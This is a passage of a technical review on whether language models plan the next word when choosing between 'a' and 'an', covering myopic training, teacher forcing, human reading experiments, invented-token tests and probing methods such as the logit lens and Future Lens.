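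On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 nats per token, and the myopic model achieved about 94% of that reduction. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

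Wu and colleagues also tested the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size from the 70-million model upwards. Pre-caching therefore seems to matter more in larger models, but this evidence is less direct. Their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they took models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further on sequences of 64 tokens. Part of the gap may come from taking away a method the model already used, and sequences this short leave few later tokens that preparation could help with.

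A small myopia gap is not evidence against lookahead when a model chooses between "a" and "an". Representing "accountant" at "is" helps the model predict the next token, "an", so even myopic training would reward it. The gap concerns preparation that doesn't help predict the next token, which matters more for words further ahead.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76, compared with the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues had found. The larger gap may be partly because Rofin and colleagues also stopped later losses from adjusting the parameters that turn old hidden states into keys and values, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. This left their myopic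 models with less to learn from.

They also describe circuit sharing, another way a useless-looking feature can arise. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps in one place can also appear where it doesn't help. In the accountant example, the model needs to represent "accountant" after "is an" to predict the noun. The parameters that produce this representation also operate one position earlier, at "is", so "accountant" might be readable there without affecting the article. This is the "represented but unused" candidate, and it could occur without any training pressure to prepare for the noun.

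Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it represented, to some extent, squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They traced how these representations developed in training and found no clear contribution from the immediate prediction, a small one from pre-caching and a larger one from circuit sharing.

Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict, from a hidden state, tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied less on features that mostly affected later predictions. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against "implicit planning". The result fits lookahead at the article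 equally well, because an "accountant" feature that immediately raises the probability of "an" and also predicts the noun is the kind of feature the maps relied on most.

Two studies tested whether preparing for later tokens makes the next prediction worse. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model that took its past hidden states from a separate, ordinary model, so it had no reason to prepare for later tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra token after every token of the text and made the prediction there, leaving the original position free to store information for later. The loss fell at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 for a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 for one with 1.68 billion.

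Much of that gain comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a version with the same extra step but without the separation. The full design beat it by only about 0.02 at every size, so the gain grows with size because of the extra step. Preparation seems to compete with prediction, but in models of this size it makes prediction only slightly worse.

### Feeding the model the correct previous token

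During pre-training, a model predicts each token from the true text before it, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead, even on a task with an easy solution.

In the task, several separate chains of points lead outwards from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one chain. The model has to write the chain from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to pick the right chain. The simplest way to do this is to follow the links back from the goal. At every later step, the model only has to look up which point follows the previous one.

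Teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous point, so the model quickly learns the lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call a "Clever Hans cheat" after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. After that, only the first step could still train the model to work back from the goal, and there it would have to find a whole sequence of operations at once. With $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ sequences, and a partly correct one usually gives no better answer than a wrong one.

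The experiments matched this account. After training on 200,000 graphs, both GPT-2 models and Mamba, which has a different architecture, chose the first step no better than chance, so with five chains they were right about one time in five. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, most models followed that chain to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training models to write the path backwards, which makes every step a lookup, largely solved the problem. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also largely solved it, but only on some of the easier graphs.

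Teacher forcing could weaken the pressure to look ahead at an article because it makes the noun easier to predict. In the invented example, "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.60 to 0.86. But to predict "accountant", the model still has to learn which profession fits the description, and this also helps it predict the article. In the graph task, the model learns to follow links forwards by predicting the later steps, but the first step requires following them backwards. Teacher forcing is therefore more likely to hinder lookahead when an early token depends on several steps of computation that the model doesn't learn by predicting other tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest story-writing as such a case, since an author may have to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the text, but they did not test this.

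### Training on the model's own output

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer, receives a score for it, and is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely. Murphy and Kinniment expected this to encourage non-myopia in their sense, because the model's choice of each token now affects the tokens after it, and therefore the score.

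Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning scores an answer 1 if it contains "accountant" and 0 otherwise, and that the average score starts at 0.60. If the model always writes "an" and changes nothing else, the average rises to 0.86. Under pre-training, always writing "an" would raise the loss, because "an" is the correct next word only 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning can thus favour settling on one word where pre-training favours spreading probability over several. But it need not make the model represent "accountant" before writing the article, because a stronger direct association between the prompt and "an" would raise the score just as much.

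Murphy and Kinniment tried to detect such an effect in InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. They used more than 1,000 prompts to ask models to choose at random between two options, A and B, one containing toxic text and the other a friendly greeting. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models favoured the letter of the friendly option, although the letters are neutral.

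The result is inconclusive, as Murphy and Kinniment concede. The toxic text was already in the prompt next to its letter, so a model could avoid the letter by association without anticipating that it would have to write the text. Most of the fine-tuned models had also learned by imitating highly rated answers, not by reinforcement learning. Murphy and Kinniment proposed comparing prompts that call for only the letter with prompts that call for the full text. A stronger preference when the full text is required would be evidence of anticipation.

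One commenter on the post doubted that reinforcement learning adds a new ability. The commenter thought a pre-trained model already computes properties of the next token that amount to predictions about later ones, and that reinforcement learning mainly finds and uses these properties. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the commenter is right, suppressing "accountant" should already lower the probability of "an" in the pre-trained model, and reinforcement learning should mainly change the size of that effect.

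## Testing the choice of article from the outside

The simplest test of lookahead needs only a model's output probabilities. A tester writes a prompt that implies a noun and compares the probability of "a" with that of "an". The result can't distinguish lookahead from a direct association between prompt and article, but it can show whether the model does better than the base rate. A version with invented words can also rule out memorised pairs of article and noun.

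### Building the prompts

Prompts work best in pairs that differ by one word. "Someone who designs buildings is" calls for "an architect", while "Someone who constructs buildings is" calls for "a builder". The grammar is the same and the topic almost the same, so neither is likely to explain a difference in the article. Gwern's comparison of a tiger with an orangutan lacked this control.

With a single pair of prompts, the word "designs" might favour "an". Adding "Someone who designs clothes is", which calls for "a fashion designer", tests for this, because a model that had only linked "designs" to "an" would get it wrong. A model that had only linked "buildings" to "an" would fail on the builder prompt. To get all three right, a model has to respond to the verb and object together, as it must to work out the profession.

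The prompt should also leave little doubt about the noun. Psychologists measure this by cloze probability, the share of people who continue a sentence with a given word. If "a bookkeeper" is also a good answer, a tester who marks "a" as wrong will count some correct forecasts as failures. To avoid this, the tester can get the model's noun probabilities from a prompt that needs no article, such as "Job title of someone who handles financial records:", and add up those for nouns that begin with a vowel sound. The tester then compares that total with the share of the two articles' combined probability that goes to "an" after the original prompt.

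A tester who records only the most probable token loses most of the information. Suppose that changing one word in the prompt raises the probability of "an" from 0.05 to 0.40 and lowers that of "a" from 0.90 to 0.55. The most probable token is still "a", but the odds of "an" against "a" have grown thirteenfold, which the tester can see only by recording both probabilities.

The worked example before the prompt may also influence the model's choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen drew their examples at random from their own dataset, in which "a" is the usual article. Most of their prompts therefore contain an earlier "is a", which an induction head would tend to repeat. Running each prompt twice, once after an example with "a" and once after an example with "an", would show how much the example affects the choice.

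A model can't match an article to a noun it hasn't learned. To check that the models had learned the nouns, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the correct article and recorded the next word. Qwen-3 models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun in over 80% of cases, and the smaller ones did moderately well. The check is slightly lenient because the article is a hint. For example, "an" rules out "bookkeeper".

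### The same test on human readers

Psychologists ran into several of these problems first. In *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005), 32 people read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second. The sentence about the boy who went outside to fly something ended in "a kite" for some readers and "an airplane" for others. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller for words that are easier to process in context.

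A larger N400 at the noun is ambiguous. Readers may have predicted "kite", or they may have predicted nothing and found "airplane" harder to fit into the sentence once they saw it. The articles avoid this ambiguity because "a" and "an" fit the meaning of the sentence equally well.

DeLong and colleagues used articles with cloze probabilities from 0 to 96%, so they could test whether the reaction was graded. They sorted the articles into ten groups by cloze probability and compared the groups' average responses. Less predictable articles produced a larger N400. At the top of the head, the correlation between cloze probability and the N400 had a magnitude of 0.68 for articles and 0.79 for nouns.

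Nieuwland and colleagues objected that this analysis had reduced 2,560 readings to ten group averages. The group with the least predictable articles contained 37.5% of the readings and the group with the most predictable ones about 4%, yet both counted equally. With only ten points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.09 to 0.92. In their own nine-laboratory experiment with 334 readers, they also analysed each reading separately. Raising the cloze probability from 0 to 100% changed the response by 2.22 microvolts at the noun and by 0.29 at the article, with a confidence interval for the article from −0.08 to 0.67. They also found a difference of 0.16 microvolts, also not significant, before the article had appeared on the screen, which the article can't have caused.

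Nieuwland and colleagues also tested whether the readers were sensitive to the a/an rule. The readers saw 80 short sentences in which the noun followed either the right or the wrong article, as in "David found a apple". In every laboratory, their brains reacted to nouns after the wrong article, so insensitivity to the rule can't explain the missing effect in the main experiment. The readers may not have anticipated the noun's first sound, or they may have kept expecting "kite" after "an", with a word such as "old" in between.

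The original team replied with a reanalysis in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading* (Urbach, DeLong and colleagues, 2020). In *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?* (2020), Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler tested 120 readers of German, where the article's form depends on the noun's gender. The effect went in the expected direction but was too uncertain to be conclusive.

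*Prediction in the maze* (Husband, 2022) reused the sentences from the nine-laboratory study in an experiment without brain recordings. At each step of a "maze", the reader sees two words and picks the one that continues the sentence. Husband recruited 40 people and analysed the responses of 36. They took 46 milliseconds longer over unexpected articles and 362 milliseconds longer over unexpected nouns. Without the five people who were slowest at the articles, the effect there shrank to 19 milliseconds, which was still statistically significant. Slow responders may have shown a larger effect because anticipating a word's sound takes time, and readers in the maze set their own pace.

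Husband also split the results by article. The delay was 65 milliseconds for an unexpected "an" and 22 milliseconds for an unexpected "a", and only the delay for "an" was significant on its own. The difference between the delays was not significant, so it is weak evidence that "an" is the more sensitive case for people too.

Researchers have largely stopped asking whether readers predict words and now ask when, why and how they do it, according to *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (Copeland and Payne, 2026). They still disagree about whether prediction happens all the time.

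Some of these lessons carry over to language models. The equivalent of the "a apple" control is a prompt that already contains the noun, such as "Profession: accountant. She is". If a model writes "a" there, its problem is applying the a/an rule, not finding the noun. The difference that appeared before the article suggests also testing a neutral prompt, such as "Someone who works with buildings is", to measure the model's preference between the articles without the decisive verb.

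Noise matters much less because a tester can read a model's probabilities directly. Repeating a prompt adds almost no information, so the effective sample size is the number of different prompts. Hanna and Ameisen used 105 nouns that take "an", including 22 professions. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 105 nouns and about 17 for 22.

### "A" and "an" in Qwen-3

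Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is the default. The table shows how four invented models would score on the mix of nouns in Hanna and Ameisen's dataset, 353 that take "a" and 105 that take "an". Recall is the share of "a" nouns, or of "an" nouns, for which the model picks the right article.

| Invented model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Overall accuracy | Average of the two recalls |
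|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "a" | 1.00 | 0 | 77% | 50% |
| Writes "an" at random 23% of the time | 0.77 | 0.23 | 65% | 50% |
| Never wrong on "a", misses half of "an" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 89% | 75% |
| Equally good at both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85% | 85% |

The model that misses half of the "an" nouns has a higher overall accuracy than the one that gets 85% of both kinds right. A model that ignores the prompt and always writes "a" also scores higher on overall accuracy than one that ignores the prompt but uses both articles at their correct rates. Reporting recall separately for "a" and "an" avoids both problems. Both recalls are needed because a model that always wrote "an" would have perfect recall for "an".

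Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write a description for each noun, then removed or rewrote the bad ones by hand. They recorded which token each model gave the highest probability after the description. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose smoothly through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. They also tested a model with 32 billion parameters and concluded that only models with at least 14 billion succeed consistently.

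Developers had trained these models further to follow instructions. The versions from before that training did slightly better, with higher recall of "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the task resembles ordinary pre-training text. Choosing the right article therefore doesn't seem to depend on the later training.

The 14-billion-parameter model's recall of "an" can't be explained by base rate alone, but it could still come from a direct association. Larger models can both store more associations and compute more, so the rise in recall with model size is consistent with either retrieval or lookahead.

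The smallest models' zero recall also does not rule out an influence from the later noun. Recall counts only the top-ranked token, so the noun could make "an" more likely but still less likely than "a". GPT-3's 45% for "an" before "orangutan" would have counted as a failure. To find out whether the small models respond to the noun at all, a tester would have to compare their probability of "an" after descriptions of architects with their probability of "an" after descriptions of builders.

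### "There are 1 dog"

In the same study's subtraction task, one prompt describes 2 cats, 1 of which went away, and ends with "Now, there". The model should continue with "is" if one animal is left and "are" otherwise. Hanna and Ameisen told the models to repeat and complete the sentence, and switched off the mode in which Qwen-3 writes out its reasoning before answering.

This removes two weaknesses of the article task. Only one number is correct, so a model has no equivalent of "bookkeeper" to fall back on. The number also doesn't depend on a fact about the world that a small model may not have learned. "Are" is again the default. The dataset has 360 prompts, with numbers from 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. If it combines every pair of numbers with every animal, which would give 360 prompts, "is" is correct in 80 of them, or 22%.

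All the models did well when the answer was "are". When it was "is", the two smallest failed and the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance. Models with 8 billion or more parameters were always right, so this ability appears at a smaller size than reliable use of "an".

The small models' errors did not come from bad arithmetic. Every model produced the correct number every time when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, and the smaller models still did so almost every time when the supplied verb was wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". In these smaller models, the verb and the number hardly affected each other.

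The check shows that the small models have the number when they write it, one step after the verb, but not whether they had it in time to choose the verb. Three explanations are consistent with "there are 1 dog". A model may do the subtraction only after writing the verb, when the number is the next token. It may already have the number at "there", but in too late a layer to affect the verb. Or it may have the number early enough but never have learned to connect it with "is". Only the third is a failure to use available information. Telling them apart requires decoding the hidden state at "there".

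Instruction training slightly lowered performance on "an" but greatly raised it on "is". Only the instruction-trained models reached a high recall of "is", although the others could do the subtraction too. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the emphasis on mathematics in instruction training. It seems more likely that models learn each kind of agreement separately, depending on how often it appears in training, than that they either have or lack one general skill of looking ahead, because then performance on the two tasks should have changed together.

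In the Spanish task, a description such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) should lead to "el pulpo" (the octopus). An adjective before the noun doesn't change the correct article, and the classes are nearly balanced, with 223 nouns that take "el" and 188 that take "la". A model that always wrote "el" would score only 54%. The models did worst on this task, although in principle it is the best designed of the three. Recall of "el" was high but never perfect at any model size. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6.

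Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese. They report whether models can name the noun only for the two English tasks, so missing vocabulary may explain some of the errors. The prompts could also mislead a model. The octopus description begins with "El" because "animal" is masculine, but a whale description that began the same way would have to lead to "la ballena". A model that repeated the description's article would often be right about octopuses and wrong about whales. A tester could control for this by describing each noun twice, once with a masculine word and once with a feminine one.

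### Words that no model has met

Even carefully chosen real nouns may have appeared with their articles many times in a model's training data. Kim and Lee therefore tested tokens they had invented. They call this a wug test, after a made-up word in Jean Berko's 1958 study of children's grammar. English speakers who have never heard of a "wug" still know that two of them are "wugs", so they must be applying a pattern.

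Kim and Lee first had to find out how the embeddings of ordinary tokens encode sound. They scanned up to 500,000 Wikipedia pages for tokens that directly follow "a" or "an". They kept those that occurred at least 30 times and followed the same article at least 95% of the time. For each of three models with one to three billion parameters, this left about 8,900 to 9,900 ordinary tokens and a few dozen exceptions.

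They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's embedding. The weights form a direction $d$ in the space of embeddings. The product $E^\top d$ measures how far an embedding $E$ lies along that direction, and it should be high for tokens like "apple" and low for tokens like "banana".

A classifier trained on all the tokens could have succeeded by detecting the first letter, since embeddings contain some information about spelling. Kim and Lee therefore trained theirs only on tokens whose first letter suggests the right article and tested it on the exceptions. These include "hour" and "honor", which take "an", and "university" and "one", which take "a". A rule based on the first letter would get all of them wrong. The classifier got all 41 right for Llama, 39 out of 41 for Qwen (missing "heir" and "honors") and 49 out of 50 for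 Gemma (missing the word fragment "hei").

The information appears to lie almost entirely along this one direction. When Kim and Lee removed the direction from every embedding and trained a new classifier on what was left, it did no better than chance. A small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, also scored near chance.

The direction might represent "takes 'an'" rather than a vowel sound, because the labels come from which article a token follows, not from recordings or a pronouncing dictionary. A model could have learned where "hour" belongs on the direction from many examples of "an hour". The success on exceptions excludes a rule based on spelling, but the model could still have memorised the article for each word.

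The invented tokens are a test of whether models use the direction for words they haven't memorised. Kim and Lee drew 500 random embeddings $z$ from a distribution with the same average and spread as those of real tokens. They removed each one's component along $d$ and put back an amount $\alpha$ of their choice:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z^\top d)\,d + \alpha\, d$$

Each invented token had 30 versions that differed only in $\alpha$, which ranged from below the average for words that take "a" to above the average for words that take "an". This is a stricter form of comparing prompts that differ in one word. The embeddings were about as far from the centre of the vocabulary as those of real words, but much less similar to their nearest neighbours, so they weren't near-copies of existing words.

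The model had to translate a short Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [invented token]". Chinese doesn't distinguish between "a" and "an", so the source sentence doesn't indicate which article to use. The English translation began with "I saw", and Kim and Lee measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" as the next token.

Moving an invented token along the direction changed the article in all three models. Nearly all of the 500 tokens led to "a" when placed at the average position of words that take "a", and most led to "an" when placed at the average position of words that take "an". The weaker preference for "an" fits the base rate, since "a" is the more common article.

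Neither stored pairs such as "an accountant" nor spelling can explain this result, because the invented tokens are new and have no spelling. Even if models learn each real word's position along the direction separately, they use that position in the same way for any word.

But because the invented token is in the Chinese sentence, attention could carry its position along the direction directly to where the model chooses the article, perhaps without the rest of the word. The test therefore covers only the second step of lookahead in the accountant example, from a word to its article, and not the first, from a description to the word. Kim and Lee address the first step by decoding and altering hidden states on ordinary Wikipedia text.

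In one experiment, a tester could train a model on sentences that teach it an invented profession without putting "a" or "an" before the word, such as "Maria works as the town's" followed by the new token. The test prompt would then describe the job without naming it. If the model's choice of article varied with the token's position along the direction, neither a memorised pairing of article and word nor a word in the prompt could explain the choice.

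### Other languages and direct questions about sound

Kim and Lee repeated the invented-word test in four more languages, using one model per language, with sizes from 1.2 to 8 billion parameters. They found a separate direction for each language, because the relevant feature differs between them.

| Language | Forms | What decides between them | Where the deciding word stands |
|---|---|---|---|
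| Korean | Object particle "eul" or "reul" | Whether the word ends in a consonant | Before the particle |
| Turkish | Ending "-de"/"-te" or "-da"/"-ta" ("at", "in") | Whether the last vowel is a front or a back vowel | Before the ending |
| Italian | Article "un" or "uno" | The sounds at the start of the word | After the article |
| French | Article "le"/"la" or "l'" | Whether the word begins with a vowel sound | After the article |

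In all four languages, moving the invented token along the direction clearly shifted the models' choice towards the matching form, although the models differed in which form they favoured by default. The Korean and Turkish results are evidence that models apply sound patterns to new words, but they have no bearing on lookahead, because the word is already in the text when the model chooses the ending. Only Italian and French pose the same problem as "a" and "an", and even there the model had already seen the invented word in the sentence it was translating.

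Kim and Lee also put each of the English tokens into the phrase "the" plus the invented noun. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the noun begins with a consonant sound or, in another version of the prompt, a vowel sound. If the model used the same information as for the article, its answers should have changed steadily as the token moved along the direction. The effect was inconsistent and much weaker than for the articles, with no steady shift towards the expected answer.

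Kim and Lee attribute this to how models learn. Text often contains "an hour", so a model can learn to choose the article from those examples. Statements about how "hour" sounds are much rarer and come from a different kind of text, so a model may learn them separately. Another possible explanation is that the direction represents "takes 'an'" and has little to do with sound. A third is that models this small answer such questions badly for any word. Asking the same questions about "hour" and "university" would test that.

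Under any of these explanations, a model's answers to questions about a word are a poor guide to how it chose the article. A model may fail to say that "hour" begins with a vowel sound and still write "an hour" every time. If a model says it wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant", that explanation is new text that it produced after writing both words.

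## Reading the later word from the model's hidden state

To find out whether a model represents "accountant" when it reaches "is", researchers have to examine its hidden states. They run the model on many texts that contain an article and record the hidden state just before each article at every layer. Then they choose a map, a fixed calculation that turns the hidden state into a guess about the word after the article. If the map has parameters to learn, it is called a probe, and they fit it on most of the texts and test it on the rest. They compare the map's accuracy with that of a baseline, a way of guessing that doesn't use the hidden state.

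### Using the model's own output step

The simplest map needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the calculation that GPT-2 uses to turn its last hidden state into scores and applied it to earlier layers. This is the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a score):

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, "norm" is a rescaling step, and $W$ is the model's table for converting a hidden state into scores. In GPT-2's early layers, the results were often nonsense. By the middle layers, they were mostly sensible guesses about the next token, which the later layers refined. After the text "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". "Massive" doesn't fit after "an", so the guess at that layer seems to have matched the meaning of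 the sentence before it matched the article.

At "is", the last layer's guess should be "an", because that is the next token. If "accountant" ranked high in a middle layer, that would be fairly good evidence that the hidden state represents the word, since nobody trained the lens to find it. If "accountant" doesn't appear, we learn little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens fails on several models. In two of them, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens can also give some tokens much more probability, on average, than the model's final output does, so an apparent preference for "a" in a middle layer could come from the lens.

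One cause is that middle layers may store information in a different format from the one the output step expects. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues therefore adds a learned conversion for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

$A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are fitted to reproduce the model's own final probabilities rather than the token that came next in the text. Training therefore does not push the probe to learn patterns in language that the model has not learned. But both lenses predict the next token, and "accountant" comes one position later.

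### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the idea by asking whether a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, is enough to predict what the model will write two or more tokens later. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the hidden state at "in" leads to "New", and the question is whether "York" can already be read from it.

They tried four methods. Two were linear maps from the hidden state, one directly to the vocabulary and the other to the last-layer hidden state at a later position, which the model's output step then decodes. In the other two, they transplanted the hidden state into GPT-J while it was processing an unrelated text and let the model continue from there. One of these used a general phrase as the text, such as a request to say more about something, and the other used a string of ten artificial embeddings that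 they had optimised to make the model produce the later token.

The linear maps were trained on 100,000 tokens, and the string was optimised on 10,000 of these. The test set had 1,000 tokens, and all samples came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. With the optimised string, the decoded token matched the model's own later output more than 48% of the time at the best layers. A baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other reached 20.1% for the token after next. The linear maps also beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the end of the network.

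However, to decode "York" with the best method, Pal and colleagues first added "New" after the transplanted state, so the model could also base its prediction on which words usually follow "New". In the accountant example, adding "an" would by itself rule out "bookkeeper". The linear maps aren't given the added word, so they are better for studying articles.

### A forecast at the article

Kim and Lee applied the second kind of linear map to "a" and "an" in their three small models. For each layer $\ell$ they fitted

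$$F_\ell(h_t^\ell) = W_\ell h_t^\ell + b_\ell$$

where $t$ is the position just before the article ("is" in the example). The output is an estimate of the model's last hidden state one position later, at "an", where the model predicts the following word. If $D$ is the model's output step and $P_{t+1}$ is the distribution that the model really computes after the article, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{t+1}\,\|\,D(F_\ell(h_t^\ell))\big)\big]$$

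The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The map therefore has to use the hidden state before the article to predict the model's whole probability distribution for the token after the article.

Each example was a pair of consecutive Wikipedia sentences, with the article in the second sentence. There were 50,000 examples for each article. Across both articles, 90,000 examples were used for training and 10,000 for testing, and no pair appeared in both sets. The target was the word immediately after the article, even if it was an adjective.

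Kim and Lee also required $W_\ell$ to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the hidden state but can't stretch it. They did this so they could run the map backwards in a later experiment, where they changed the hidden state to see whether the article changed. The restriction also makes the probe weaker, since it can't amplify a faint signal. In the late layers, maps without the restriction did no better.

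A map succeeded on a test if the word that actually followed was among its five most probable tokens. In late layers, the maps succeeded about 90% of the time in all three models. As a control, Kim and Lee repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen word in place of the article, and accuracy was much lower. In Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the best results were 81.8% for articles and 45.1% for random words. Accuracy reached 91.4% for articles and 36.9% for random words in an Italian model, and 94.8% and 57.0% in a French one.

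The control shows that the training procedure alone doesn't produce 90%, but not that the model forecasts the word in order to choose the article. In one control example, "atomic" is followed by "particles". Much of what makes "particles" likely is the word "atomic" itself, so a map that starts before "atomic" has to predict both words. An article adds little information about the next word beyond its first sound, so the state just before the article already contains nearly everything the model needs to predict that word. Accuracy could therefore be higher at articles even if the forecast played no part in choosing them. A predictor given only the text up to "is" would be a more direct comparison, because it would show how much of the 90% the topic alone can explain.

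The layer at which the later word becomes readable also matters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at the final layer, after which only the output step remains. A word that first becomes readable there can't have shaped earlier computation at the same position, so the layer where decoding begins to work is more informative than the layer where it works best. Kim and Lee found that the forecast appears in earlier layers than those where changing the hidden state changes the article, an order that fits lookahead.

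### What the filter removes

Kim and Lee kept an example only if the model's top predictions for the article and for the word after it both matched the text. They filtered the random words the same way, so the comparison between the two is fair, but the 90% applies only to examples where the model predicted both the article and the word correctly.

Suppose the accountant prompt occurs 100 times in the data, followed by the nouns in the invented proportions: 60 times by "accountant", 25 by "bookkeeper", 10 by "auditor" and 5 by "clerk". The model's top article is "an", so the filter drops the 30 texts with "a". After "an", the model's top noun is "accountant", so the filter also drops the 10 texts with "auditor", leaving only the 60 with "accountant". A map that always ranks "accountant" first is right for all 60, but it would be right for only 60% of the original texts.

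The result therefore measures how often the map finds the later word when the text matches the model's top continuation. It doesn't estimate how often a model has a forecast when it writes an article. In the Future Lens experiments, accuracy for the token after next was 26% when GPT-J gave its top next token a probability below 30%, and 95% when that probability was above 90%. Accuracy on articles probably depends on confidence too, and this kind of filter tends to select confident cases.

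The filter also removes the model's mistakes, such as writing "a" where the text has "an architect". We therefore can't use the filtered data to tell whether, in those cases, "architect" was missing from the hidden state or was there without affecting the choice of article.

The result also can't show whether the model has settled on one word or is weighting several. In the example, the 60 texts look the same whether the model has settled on "accountant" or gives it a weight of 0.60. The map is also trained to predict the distribution after the real article, so when that article is "an", it learns to leave out "bookkeeper" even if the hidden state at "is" represents it strongly. To look for competing nouns, an experimenter could force each article in turn, fit one map to each resulting distribution, and apply both maps to the same hidden state.

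Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models keep track of alternatives. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured how much the codes for different parts of a computation have in common. They concluded that models retain information about correct continuations they don't write, and that the amount varies with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. This fits weighted candidates better than commitment to one word, though Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

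### How far ahead a probe can read

Ma and Rui tested whether later tokens can generally be read from a model's hidden state in ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, always choosing the most probable token. For each layer, they trained linear probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token $k$ places ahead, and validated them on the other 200. The baseline guessed the most frequent tokens regardless of context.

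Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and at eight tokens it was no better than the baseline in any layer of any of the three models. So a hidden state doesn't normally contain an easily readable copy of the next eight tokens, and the much better results from the same kind of probe for rhyming words at a similar distance need an explanation. With about 21,000 test tokens, chance variation hardly affects the result. But the training set was small for a probe that has to choose from a whole vocabulary, and a stronger probe might have beaten the baseline at eight tokens.

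Probes can predict broad categories much further ahead than exact words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories and divided them into 23,355 events. They labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. Probes on the hidden state at the end of an event could predict the labels of at least the next four events better than guessing from the labels' base rates.

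But Jung and colleagues also trained predictors that used only the text, which a separate model had converted into numerical summaries. The probes did reliably better than these predictors on the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had no reliable advantage on later events. A reader who knew the story so far could presumably have made similar predictions, so decoding an event four steps ahead is weak evidence that the model has worked it out.

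### Readable but not used

A model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so a hidden state $h$ can't contain more information about a later word $w$ than the text does:

$$I(h; w) \le I(\text{text}; w)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model's layers can only make the information easier to extract. When a probe succeeds, the model has done part of the extraction and the probe has done the rest, and we can't tell from the probe's accuracy how much each did.

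The counting model that Hanna and Ameisen describe shows how misleading this can be. Suppose it writes 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding 2 to the last number each time. At "4", it only has to compute 6. A probe trained on the token two places ahead will correctly predict 8 whenever the hidden state represents 4, but only because the probe has learned to add 4, not because the model has already computed 8.

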